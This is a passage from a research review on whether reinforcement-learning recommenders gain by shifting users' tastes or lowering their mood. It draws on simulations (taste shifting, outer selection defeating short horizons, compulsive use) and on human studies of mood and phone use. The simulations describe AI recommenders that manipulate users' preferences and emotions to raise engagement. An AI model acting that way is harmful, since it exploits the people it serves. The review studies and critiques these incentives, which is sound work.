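The RL recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting users' tastes toward one part of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, what those users watched had no value to them. The short-sighted recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

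The penalty adds the second and third scores to the reward, with the same weight as engagement, so a recommender gets less reward if it leads people to items they wouldn't otherwise have liked. The penalty cut the RL recommender's engagement by 30%, to slightly less than the short-sighted recommender got without any penalty. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform that values a 0.1% rise in daily users would probably disagree. The penalized short-sighted recommender kept more engagement but protected users' tastes less well.

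These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, with exact knowledge of how tastes change. No platform has that knowledge, so Carroll and colleagues also tried to learn from logs how tastes change. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of what users had seen and chosen. The network estimates a user's current tastes and predicts the next choice. It can also be used to simulate how a new recommender would change users' tastes over time, before anyone deploys it.

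When the RL recommender trained on the network's imitation users instead of the original ones, the penalty reduced engagement by 14% but still prevented most of the shift. The network also ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the score of the worst one, the unpenalized RL recommender. Judged by users' initial tastes, its estimate was 1.28, while the true score was −0.08.

Learning from logs is a promising way to find out how real users change, because researchers don't have to assume the direction of the effect in advance. But the logs in this test came from simulated users, and the method needs a known rule that connects the hidden state to choices. People tend to pick what they like, which suggests a rule for tastes, but there is no obvious rule for mood, because it's unclear whether a sad person picks sad songs or comedy. A random feed is also a strange standard for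 "natural" mood, since a feed full of war reports could itself lower users' mood.

Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which an RL recommender would act on its incentive to shift users' tastes, and that real settings may differ.

### How selection can defeat a short horizon

A platform might hope to avoid all this by setting γ to 0. Krueger and colleagues tested that idea with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. The reward depends on what it does now and what it did in the last round:

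| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner with γ = 0 should therefore defect every round and average −0.5, although it could average 0 by cooperating. A REINFORCE learner with γ = 0 did so when trained on its own.

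Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer process that trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. They kept γ at 0 and did not change the reward. In large populations, learners now often ended up cooperating. Those that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the outer process copied them, along with their tendency to cooperate.

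Surprisingly, this also happened when the outer process selected learners after every round, using only that round's reward. Krueger and colleagues argue that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it already benefits from that earlier cooperation. Q-learning with γ = 0 could fail similarly without any outer process, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. The learner credited an action for the favourable situation its earlier actions had created.

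The same mistake could affect mood. In the two-mood model, suppose a system with γ = 0 can't observe mood and has been showing everyone dispiriting content. Most of its users would already be low, so it would measure 12.5 minutes per session for that content and 10.8 for the occasional ordinary session, and it would keep showing the dispiriting content.

Krueger and colleagues also built a small simulation of news recommendation. A user's interest in a topic grows whenever an article on it appears at the top of the page. Users come back more often if they like what they see and less often if they don't. The recommender's only task is predicting which article the user will click on. When an outer process selected among 20 recommenders by accuracy, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. User populations typically shrank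 to a single type within a few hundred steps.

The rules of the simulation guarantee that users' interests drift. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those under selection caused more drift than the others when accuracy was above 60%. Below that they caused less, so apparently only fairly good predictors could exploit the effect.

Krueger and colleagues didn't study A/B tests, so the earlier comparison with platforms that keep whichever version has the best retention is an inference. In an A/B test, each version usually keeps its own group of users for days or weeks. If a version changes those users in a way that brings them back, their return visits count toward its retention, even if it was trained only to get the next click. Engineers then launch the winning version and develop the next candidates from it.

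The length of the test then acts as a horizon. In the two-mood model, dispiriting content first leads in total viewing in the fifth session. If people open the app once a day, this content would fail a three-day test but pass a three-week one.

In the toy experiments, population-based training runs many rounds of selection and can copy whatever a learner has picked up, down to its individual parameters. Platforms compare fewer versions, which differ mainly in ways their engineers intended, so a platform can select a version that lowers mood only if one turns up among them. YouTube's AI agents propose and test changes to the reward themselves, which makes its selection process more like population-based training.

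Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It rotates learners through copies of the environment so that a different learner receives the benefit of any investment. This largely restored short-sighted behaviour in the game but didn't work well in the news simulation. A platform could do the equivalent by reassigning users to different versions of its recommender every day. That would make it harder for a version to gain by lowering users' mood, but also harder to tell whether users stayed loyal because a version served them well.

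### A recommender that responds to emotions

The simulation by Jain and colleagues comes closest to modeling mood. Their recommender switches to RL when a user has been in a negative state for about three days. It reduced the time users spent in negative states from 5.22 to 2.14 days out of 30, and average engagement fell by only 2.25% compared with a model that always maximized engagement. Taken at face value, this suggests a platform could look after people's emotions with little loss of engagement.

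The simulation treats engagement as a sign of happiness and a sharp drop in engagement as a sign of stress, so a recommender that keeps people active appears to keep them happy. The reinforcement learning component also receives a bonus whenever a user leaves a negative state, so, as expected, it learns to move users out of those states. A separate model predicts the users' emotions with 98.3% accuracy, but this figure only measures agreement with labels derived from the same kind of activity data.

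The paper's own checks raise further doubts. Without the emotional part of the reward, users had 15.45 negative days, compared with 14.98 for the full system, and recovered slightly faster. Without the engagement part, negative days, recovery time and engagement did not change, and only the average emotional tone was slightly worse. If the two parts do so little, they can't explain the improvement in the main result. The full system's 14.98 negative days are also hard to reconcile with the 2.14 reported earlier.

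### Compulsive use and fatigue

In two simulations of compulsive use, the user learns by reinforcement learning. The recommender is a bandit, a simple learner that keeps a running average of how well each option has done lately and mostly picks the best. These simulations show how a person might get stuck in compulsive use, but they can't show what a long-horizon recommender would do, because the bandit doesn't look ahead.

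Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) give each simulated user in *Balancing Benefits and Risks* two ways of deciding, one habitual and one that plans ahead. Users can pursue a healthy state, do nothing much, or use social media. Social media is rewarding at first, but long use can have harmful after-effects. The researchers ran 900 simulations for each setting and counted users as "addicted" if they did not follow the policy that was best for them in the long run. The more weight users gave to planning, the fewer became addicted.

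In another test, the researchers set the chance of reaching the healthy state to zero, so that users never discovered it, and many more became addicted. They take this to show the danger of not understanding one's situation. But addiction also rose among users who relied on habit alone, without planning, so the result may owe as much to the lack of a healthy alternative.

In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) extended the model. One part of their recommender gains a point when a user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user refuses. A second part gains when users stay away and loses when they stay too long. They compared this design with a recommender in which both parts maximized engagement, over 200 runs of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

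When the recommender was driven only by engagement, most users became addicted if most of the content was addictive, and gradually left the platform if most of it wasn't. Adding the second part reduced addiction but led many users to quit altogether. A version in which both parts learned from every interaction worked better, and more users settled into moderate use. The short paper gives the direction of these results but no figures.

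Feeling bad plays a limited role in both simulations. The after-effects are a penalty for long sessions, and neither paper describes them as a reason to start another. People overuse the platform because the immediate reward is strong and the penalty comes later, which could also happen to people in a good mood.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* simulates fatigue instead. Good recommendations make people visit more often, frequent visits wear down their interest, and interest recovers with rest. Ecologists use the same kind of equations for predators and prey. If the system replaces a share *p* of its recommendations with suggestions to take a break, the visit rate settles at a level proportional to

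1/(1 − p) × [1 − (a/b) × 1/(1 − p)]

Here *a* is how fast the habit of visiting fades, and *b* is how strongly recommendations renew it. If *a*/*b* is 0.25, the formula gives 0.75 with no breaks and 1 with breaks half the time, so the system gets a third more visits by telling people to take breaks. If *a*/*b* is 0.5 or more, breaks only reduce visits.

In a test with simulated users built from a million film ratings, personalized breaks raised the number of visits by 5.98% over a recommender that never suggested any. A simpler rule, which suggests a break once use passes a fixed threshold, achieved 5.74% with the best threshold but did harm with a slightly lower one.

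The system in this model protects its users by giving them breaks because tired users visit less. If heavy use did not reduce their interest, the best number of breaks would be zero.

### Which way the effect runs

In each of these simulations, the outcome depends on a rule that the researchers wrote into the user or into the measurement:

| Simulation | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts | Opposing posts make users click more on their own side | RL recommender polarizes users |
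| Tastes on a circle | Users are easier to serve in some places | RL recommender moves users there |
| News with outer selection | Interest grows in whatever users see | Selection speeds up the drift |
| Emotion-aware recommender | Activity counts as happiness, recovery earns a bonus | Fewer "negative" days |
| Compulsive use | Long sessions bring delayed harm | Engagement-driven bandit leaves some users stuck |
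| Breaks | Heavy use wears out interest | System suggests breaks |

Google Research's *RecSim* describes a toolkit for building simulated users. It explains that developers need them because logs leave out many of the factors behind people's choices, and because a new recommender may behave very differently from the ones that produced the logs. The toolkit lets researchers compare learning methods under conditions they control. It isn't meant to produce recommenders for immediate use on a platform.

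The notebook.community tutorial *RecSim Developing an Environment* builds a version of the Choc and Kale model, in which dissatisfied users engage less. With the invented numbers used earlier, showing only Kale yields an engagement of 6.2 per item, compared with 1.2 for showing only Choc.

The figures swap if dissatisfied users engage more and the item that lowers satisfaction is the less attractive one at first. Keeping users dissatisfied then yields 6.2 per item, and keeping them satisfied yields 1.2. With no change to the learning algorithm, a long-horizon system would give up engagement at first to make its users unhappy.

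No simulation published in 2025 or 2026 seems to make low mood itself prolong use or bring people back sooner. Kuaishou's simulator for RLUR has no mood variable, and Jain and colleagues' labels largely rule out the effect.

In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate 1,000 users, each with a personality, a daily schedule, an energy level and a mood. Happy or relaxed users rated items higher than sad or stressed ones did. This doesn't settle whether recommenders gain from low mood, because ratings don't measure use, and a sad person might give videos middling ratings and still watch for hours. The researchers trained the language model on records of what people had watched, bought and rated. Such records rarely include mood, so the behavior of the simulated sad users probably reflects the model's general associations with sadness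 rather than data on sad people.

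## Studies of people: does low mood prolong use or bring users back?

Simulated users respond to mood however their designers choose, so only data on real people can show whether low mood raises a recommender's reward. Users in low mood might stay longer in a session or come back sooner, which would give a long-horizon system an incentive to lower mood. They might also leave for good, which would give it the opposite incentive.

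The best evidence comes from studies that log phone use automatically, because people estimate their own use poorly. *Smartphone use in a large US adult population* (Winbush, McDuff and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 187 adolescents overestimated their phone time by about 760 minutes a week. In the better studies, the same people are also asked about their mood repeatedly, which lets researchers compare each person's bad days with their good days. Otherwise, if gloomier people also tend to use their phones more, researchers could mistake that lasting difference between people for an effect of mood.

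### Five accounts of low mood and media use

Communication scholar Dolf Zillmann's mood management theory holds that people choose media to keep or restore a good mood. *Computationally modeling mood management theory* (Gong, Huskey and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as emotional balance. A dejected commuter might open a video app for comedy and close it once they feel better. On this theory, low mood should bring people back sooner to an app that has helped before, but it needn't make sessions longer. *Savoring the present* describes a related idea, the hedonic flexibility principle, and cites studies in which people in bad moods turned to sport, nature or a chat with a friend. If those are the alternatives to the app, low mood could take people away from it.

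A second account is that people prefer content that matches their mood. *Sad as a Matter of Evidence* cites studies in which people with depressive symptoms chose sad music and pictures. One explanation is that sad music gives them pleasure, and another is that sadness confirms how they see themselves. This account is mainly about what people choose, so low mood would lengthen sessions only if the feed supplied matching content.

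People may also go online to escape their problems, which researchers call "compensatory internet use". Marciano, Driver and colleagues (2022) describe this research in *Dynamics of adolescents' smartphone use and well-being are positive but ephemeral* and add that habit can eventually replace the original motive. Someone who wants to escape only needs distraction, so low mood could prolong use even if the videos don't improve it. For someone acting purely from habit, mood would make little difference.

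According to the withdrawal account, low mood reduces activity in general. *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations* argues that low mood, whatever its cause, reduces motivation for social, working and personal activities at once. This suggests that it would also shorten app sessions, lengthen the gaps between them and lead more people to stop using the app. But scrolling takes so little effort that people may continue after they have given up other activities.

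| Account | Longer sessions in low mood? | Sooner return? | Quitting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mood management | Only until mood lifts | Yes, if the app has helped before | More likely if the app makes people feel worse |
| Mood matching | Yes, if the feed matches the mood | No clear prediction | Less likely if the feed matches the mood |
| Escape | Yes | Yes | Less likely |
| Habit | Little change | Little change | Little change |
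| Withdrawal | No | No, later | More likely |

### Kelly and Sharot: mood and negative web pages

One assumption of the two-mood model was that users in low mood watch dispiriting content for longer than ordinary content. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, tested the related idea that people in low mood choose more negative web pages. In their first two studies, 564 people rated their mood, browsed the web freely for 20 or 30 minutes, rated their mood again and submitted their browsing history. The researchers used a word list to score how negative each page was.

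People who felt worse beforehand chose slightly more negative pages. For each standard deviation worse their mood was, the pages were 0.08 standard deviations more negative in the first study and 0.10 in the second. People who read more negative pages also felt slightly worse afterwards, by 0.04 and 0.09 standard deviations, when the researchers adjusted for their starting mood.

These correlations can't show what causes what, so Kelly and Sharot randomly assigned another 102 people to read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The negative pages lowered mood by about half a standard deviation. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes, and those who had read the negative pages chose more negative ones than the others did, by 0.44 standard deviations.

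Kelly and Sharot conclude that negative pages lower mood and that low mood leads people to more negative pages, forming a loop. Their experiment is good evidence for the first effect but weaker evidence for the second, because they randomized the pages rather than the mood. Someone who has just read about a murder may look up the trial out of curiosity, whatever their mood.

People may choose negative pages without wanting to feel bad. In a fourth study, some participants saw search results labeled with whether each page tended to make readers feel better or worse. They chose fewer negative pages than participants without labels, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). In a follow-up where all 200 participants saw the labels, they chose the positive page 48% of the time and the negative one 24%. This fits mood management theory if people often fail to foresee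 how a page will affect them.

The researchers set the length of the browsing sessions, so the results don't show whether low mood prolongs use or brings people back. They are more relevant to recommenders that only follow a user's mood. Kelly and Sharot suggest that algorithms trained on past behaviour could strengthen the loop by promoting more negative content.

### Time on the phone

Winbush and colleagues, who include researchers at Google, logged phone use by 10,099 US adults for up to four weeks and asked about their mood every day. After a week when people felt worse than usual, they used social apps about as much as before (coefficient −0.005, 95% confidence interval roughly −0.015 to 0.005) and other apps slightly less (−0.012). Day-to-day analyses gave similar results.

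The study rules out a large average effect on social app use, but not a small one that a platform would value. If the coefficient is in standard deviations of use, as the paper's other figures suggest, the top of the interval corresponds to about 20 extra seconds a day, or 0.5% of average time in social apps. For comparison, Kuaishou's first RL ranker raised watch time by 0.336%. But a system would have to worsen everyone's mood by a full unit on the study's scale to gain that 0.5%, and the best estimate is that it would gain nothing.

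Marciano and colleagues found an effect in the opposite direction. They logged phone use by 82 adolescents in Switzerland for 45 days and asked them each day how they felt. When the adolescents felt better than usual, they used their phones for longer the next day (standardized effect 0.088, 95% interval 0.035 to 0.141). The effect fell to 0.039 after three days and had almost disappeared after a week.

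Marciano and colleagues suggest that adolescents who feel good may be more eager to share things with friends. Time on a phone includes messages, calls and feeds, so longer use after a good day doesn't mean happy people watch more recommended videos. Daily totals also don't measure session length, because an hour could be one long session or twenty short ones.

Loneliness is more consistently linked to later use than general low mood is. *Bidirectional associations between smartphone usage and momentary well-being in young adults* (Elmer, Fernández and colleagues, 2025) combined phone logs with repeated surveys of 255 people in Spain and the Netherlands. When people felt lonelier than usual, they used their phones more in the following hour, especially for social media. All the measured associations were weak, though, with standardized sizes between 0.00 and 0.08.

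Anderl, Hofer and Chen (2024), in *Directly-measured smartphone screen time predicts well-being and feelings of social connectedness*, also found a difference between loneliness and sadness. A drop in feelings of social connection preceded longer phone use, but lower well-being did not, according to a passage quoted in PsyPost's *New study uncovers a vicious cycle* (2023). If loneliness prolongs use and sadness doesn't, a recommender would gain more from content that makes users feel lonely, such as pictures of other people's parties, than from content that makes them sad, such as sad songs.

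Longer studies have equally mixed results. According to a review by Marciano and colleagues, Coyne and colleagues followed 500 adolescents for eight years and found no link over time, in either direction, between depression or anxiety and time spent on social media. Puukko and colleagues followed 2,891 adolescents for six years and found that lower well-being predicted small increases in active social media use.

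*Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents' Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* (Colasante, Faulkner and colleagues, 2024) reviews further long-term studies. Heffer and colleagues found that poorer mental health predicted more social media use only among girls, and Frison and Eggermont found that depressive symptoms predicted more posting later. Posting may be a way of seeking support, and it adds less to watch time than an evening of scrolling. Most of these studies relied on people's own reports of use, and measurements a year apart are poorly suited to tracking a mood that lasts a few days.

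### Coming back sooner

The evidence that unpleasant feelings bring people back to their phones is somewhat stronger. In *Fatigue, boredom and objectively measured smartphone use at work*, Dora, van Hooff and colleagues (2021) asked 83 PhD candidates every hour on three working days how bored and tired they were, while an app logged their phone use. When boredom rose by half a standard deviation, the odds that they would use their phones in the next 20 minutes were 1.43 times as high (95% interval 1.09 to 1.92), which is a rise from the average chance of 52% to about 61%. For fatigue, the factor was 1.36.

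Bored or tired participants used their phones for about as long as usual once they had picked them up. The estimated increase was 10 seconds for boredom and 3 seconds for fatigue, and both intervals included zero. Participants also reported more boredom and fatigue after using their phones, so people could keep returning out of boredom without ever relieving it.

Boredom at work differs from low mood, however. A bored student has a dull task to escape and a phone within reach, while someone who has felt dejected for two days may not want to do anything. The log also covered all phone use, so the increase could have come from messages or news rather than recommended videos.

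*Within-Person Fluctuations in Objective Smartphone Use and Emotional Processes During Adolescence* (Rodman, Burns and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing low mood itself. The researchers followed 26 adolescents in the Boston area for up to a year, collecting phone logs and a mood questionnaire each month. The questionnaire measured positive mood with words such as "enthusiastic" and "interested", and negative mood with words such as "scared" and "irritable". If low mood means feeling flat and discouraged, it probably shows up more clearly as a drop in positive mood than as a rise in negative mood.

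For each one-point drop in positive mood, the adolescents picked up their phones and opened a social media app first 0.7 more times a day in the following month, an increase of about 2% on the average of 32. Their total time on social media didn't change detectably, which suggests shorter visits. A system rewarded for short gaps between visits, such as Kuaishou's RLUR, could gain from that pattern even if watch time stayed the same.

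This is the most direct support for the idea that low mood shortens the time between visits, but it is weak. The result comes from only the 20 adolescents who had iPhones. Rodman and colleagues also tested about 30 links between mood and later phone use, and five passed their statistical threshold, where one or two would probably have passed by chance. They compared mood in one month with phone use in the next, so the result is little evidence of whether a bad evening brings someone back by the next morning.

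Two studies with shorter gaps between surveys found no such effect. Colasante and colleagues surveyed 154 Canadian adolescents four times a day for two weeks. When the adolescents felt stronger negative emotions than usual, they were no more likely to report browsing social media by the next survey, a few hours later (−0.02, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.02). Stronger negative emotions didn't predict posting either.

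Sequeira, McKone and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Adolescent Social Media Experiences and Links to Momentary Affect*, surveyed 94 US adolescents three to five times a day for 15 days. After a rise in negative mood, the odds of social media use by the next survey were 1.13 times as high, but the interval of 0.84 to 1.52 is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Both studies asked only whether adolescents had used social media since the previous survey. Opening TikTok once or fifteen times would have produced the same answer, so the studies could easily have missed users coming back sooner when their mood was low.

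### Leaving for good

None of these studies measures whether low mood makes people more likely to quit an app. Sequeira and colleagues recruited only adolescents who used social media at least once a day, which excluded anyone who had already quit. Winbush and colleagues followed people for four weeks at most, and Rodman and colleagues had too few participants to study something as rare as quitting.

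The indirect evidence is mixed. *Bad Feelings, Best Explanations* cites findings that people with depression socialize and work less, and that antidepressants make them more sociable, which fits the withdrawal account. If people in low mood also lose interest in apps, they might delete them more often. But someone who has stopped seeing friends may depend more on a feed, and a discouraged person may keep putting off the decision to delete an app.

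The most serious gap in the evidence is about quitting, because even a small rise in departures can reverse the incentive to keep users in low mood, as it did in the two-mood model. Finding longer sessions in low mood would therefore not be enough to show that a platform gains from it; a study would also have to count the users who never came back.

### How much content changes mood

The assumption that content changes mood is plausible over minutes or hours, but the effects in ordinary use look small. Kelly and Sharot's experiment lowered mood by half a standard deviation, but it used pages chosen for being extremely negative and measured mood immediately afterwards. In Colasante and colleagues' study, browsing predicted slightly stronger negative emotions a few hours later (0.11). Sequeira and colleagues found that upsetting experiences such as bullying went with worse mood at the time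 but not at the next survey. By contrast, adolescents in *Real-world adolescent smartphone use is associated with improvements in mood* reported that their mood improved while they were on their phones. Over weeks, *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* found that heavier users differed from lighter ones in mood, but changes in a student's use mostly didn't predict changes in that student's mood. *Longitudinal Associations of Active Versus Passive TikTok Use with Depression* links passive viewing to more depression and active use to less, though these associations don't establish cause. Randomized tests of feeds, such as Facebook's 2014 study, address cause more directly.

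A long-horizon system's gain from lowering mood also depends on how long the change lasts. In one of Marciano and colleagues' analyses, about 63% of a change in well-being remained after one day and 25% after three. In the two-mood model, lowering mood benefits the system only if more than 50% of the change carries over to the next session, so 63% is just enough if users have one session a day. But the changes in that analysis had all kinds of causes, perhaps including exams, quarrels and illness, and a mood caused by a video may fade much faster.

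### Differences between people

A small average effect can hide larger effects in some individuals. Suppose that in low mood, nine users out of ten watch 1 minute less per session and the tenth watches 9 minutes more. The average change is zero, so a study of all ten would find no average effect, and a recommender that treated everyone alike would gain nothing by lowering mood. A personalized recommender could gain by lowering only the tenth user's mood, and could gain more by also cheering up the other nine, who watch more when they feel better.

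Real people seem to differ in how their well-being affects their phone use. Marciano and colleagues estimated the effect of well-being on how often each adolescent used the phone. The estimates ranged from −0.29 to 0.36, and many were close to zero. Some of the signs in the paper conflict with one another, so the spread of the estimates is more informative than their direction. Marciano and colleagues also cite a study of social media's effect on mood in which 46% of adolescents felt better after use, 10% felt worse and 44% noticed no difference.

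Some of this spread is noise, because a few weeks of surveys measure any one person imprecisely. A platform has far more behavioural data and can pool users with similar records. If some recognizable group tends to return sooner after sad clips, a system that adjusts to each user, such as RLUR, could in principle learn to treat that group differently, provided the group and the effect were large enough.

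The effect might be stronger in people who are generally lonely. Elmer and colleagues found that social media use predicted a larger rise in loneliness among these people than among others. Since loneliness also predicted more use within the hour, lonely people could be more exposed to a loop between the two. But the study didn't show that lonely people increase their use more than others do when they feel lonely, which a stronger loop would require.

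Low mood may also prolong use among people with depressive symptoms. *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life* found that they tried to improve their mood about as often as other people but succeeded less. Someone who opens an app to cheer up but doesn't feel better may keep scrolling longer than someone whose mood improves, or may give up and put the phone away. *Using the Drift Diffusion Model* notes that most research on mood and media choice has studied healthy adults, so it is unclear how lasting poor mental health affects what people choose.

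## Platform tests and company documents: do return visits show satisfaction or habit?

Platforms that optimize for return visits can answer the low-mood hypothesis by arguing that people go back to an app that leaves them better off, just as they go back to a restaurant that feeds them well. If so, a video that makes someone miserable would reduce later visits, and a reward for retention would discourage the system from recommending it. Google's study of surrogates and Kuaishou's claim that retention reflects satisfaction both relied on this idea. The objection is that people also go back to things that harm them, such as cigarettes.

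### Inferring value from return visits

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, give the defence a mathematical form. They assume that each visit to an app makes further visits more likely in two ways. One is an impulse to come back for more, which fades quickly. The other is the lasting value of what the user saw, which fades slowly. The user's visit rate at any moment is

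μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)]

Here μ is the rate at which the user would visit regardless of past visits, the sum runs over all past visits, and *t* is the time since each one. On average, each visit triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through value. The impulse effect fades at rate β₁, and the value effect fades at the slower rate β₂.

Suppose *t* is in days and β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values used in most of the paper's simulations. Suppose also that an evening of celebrity gossip triggers 0.4 further visits through impulse and 0.1 through value, while a language lesson triggers 0.1 through impulse and 0.4 through value. Immediately afterwards, the gossip raises the visit rate by 1.7 a day and the lesson raises it by 0.8. A day later, the gossip raises it by only 0.07 and the lesson by 0.15. Agarwal and colleagues use this difference in timing to estimate which items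 a user values, and then recommend items by value alone.

Both evenings trigger half a visit in total, so a platform that only counted visits would rate them equally. A reward for short return gaps, like RLUR's, would favour the gossip, because the next visit would tend to come sooner. In this model, return visits contain information about value, but only a system that separates value from impulse can use it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could also maximize daily users by making each session so engaging that impulse alone brings people back.

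They prove that, with enough data, return times can separate the two effects if the effects fade at different rates and what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Real recommenders break the second condition because they choose items partly from the record of past visits. The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million visits by a single user. Someone who opens an app ten times a day would take 280 years to make that many visits, although a platform could pool data from people with similar behaviour.

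The method could hardly tell impulse from value when both faded at the same rate. It judges an effect by how long it lasts, so if a sad video left someone low for three days and the low mood kept bringing them back, the video would appear to have lasting value. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addictive behaviour out of the model, and accept that people may keep returning to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals. They still expect return visits to be a better guide than engagement on average, because earlier studies found that value and long-term retention go together.

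### When lower engagement brought people back

The best evidence for the defence comes from tests in which platforms gave up some engagement for quality. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects this evidence. It was written after a workshop of 18 participants from seven platforms, three universities and a research institute.

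In one test, YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the group with the old ranking. Facebook ran a test in the other direction. For a random group of users, it removed some of the quality terms from the ranking, mainly those that penalized clickbait and pages full of ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else.

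According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically run tests for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a change. Tests that short would probably have counted against YouTube's change and in favour of weakening Facebook's quality terms. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to distrust early results. A new algorithm changes who joins and who leaves, and A/B tests give a biased picture of long-term performance until the mix of users settles.

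Facebook saw a similar reversal with notifications. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) describes a year-long test in which the company sent some users only a few notifications. These users visited Facebook less at first, but their use slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using it more than people who got the usual number and were more satisfied. This is one of the few long tests in which use and reported satisfaction both rose, but it changed notifications, not recommendations.

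These results support the models in which dissatisfied users gradually leave, but those models concern satisfaction with the app rather than mood. A moving film about grief would pass every quality filter in these tests even if it lowered viewers' mood.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which Meta asked users, straight after a video, how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The 63,708 answers, from 18 countries, predicted next-day returns better than likes, watch time or other survey questions did. In a 14-day A/B test, Meta added predicted answers to its ranking, which raised retention, engagement and content quality.

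Bakhshi and colleagues also averaged each person's answers about returning by type of content and compared them with answers about whether videos were worth the person's time. The correlation was 0.63, so intending to return and feeling that the time was well spent overlap a good deal, but far from completely. The question about returning also covers only whether people expect to return, not whether they want to. Someone who expects to return against their better judgement could truthfully answer "very likely".

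### The Digital Addiction experiment

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) uses an experiment to estimate how much of people's app use goes against their better judgement. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, who installed an app that logged their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

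To measure habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that these apps are habit-forming, meaning that using them today increases demand for them tomorrow.

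To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily time limits, most of which users couldn't immediately override. Using the tool was optional, but 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who already used the apps as much as they wanted, and no more, would have no reason to pay for it.

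Allcott and colleagues then combined the two results in an economic model. They took the 22 minutes as a conservative estimate of the direct effect of self-control problems. But unwanted use also strengthens the habit, which leads to more use later. Including this effect raised their estimate to 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, puts the figure at less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

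The estimate depends on the model's assumptions and comes from volunteers studied at the start of the pandemic, before short videos dominated many feeds. It rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to look more like the US population. The estimate also measures minutes of use rather than visits, so it can't show what share of return visits people would rather not make.

The result counts against the simple version of the satisfaction defence, because people clearly return to apps more than they would like. It doesn't show that they gain nothing from the apps. By the same estimate, more than two thirds of use is what people would choose, and the brief points out that a habit, such as watching a chess lesson every morning, needn't harm anyone. Return visits alone don't show whether users regret a habit or welcome it. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) suggests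 that platforms look for regret and loss of self-control among users as signs that a design fails to serve their long-term preferences.

The experiment provides little evidence about low mood. The group paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better and felt less distracted. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression didn't change significantly. People can therefore overuse an app without any detectable effect on their mood. Both treatments also reduced how often people used their phones to distract themselves from anxiety, which suggests that some of the use was a form of escape. But the researchers didn't vary anyone's mood, so they couldn't test whether low mood weakens self-control.

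Habit could, however, prolong the gain from a low mood. In the two-mood model, the extra minutes stop once the mood lifts. In the experiment, which paid people to cut their use for three weeks, about a third of the reduction (19 of 56 minutes) lasted through the next three weeks. If increases persist in the same way, and a low mood raised someone's use, part of that increase would remain after they felt better. A few bad days would presumably form a weaker habit than three weeks of paid restraint, and the effect exists only if low mood raises use.

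### A model of impulses and considered wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how a platform that sincerely wants to please its users can go wrong by assuming that what they do reflects what they want. It compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

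In their model, each user has two selves. The considered self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after every item it wants to continue with probability *q*. The impulsive self simply reacts. With probability *p*, an item makes it go straight on to the next one, whether or not the considered self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". Time spent on an item also costs the user *W*, the value of doing something else. The average session then has

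1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

items, and its net value to the considered self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the items they watched because they couldn't stop. Take *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, with values for *q* and *p* invented for illustration:

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
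| Holds interest for longer | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will accept | 0.90 | 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

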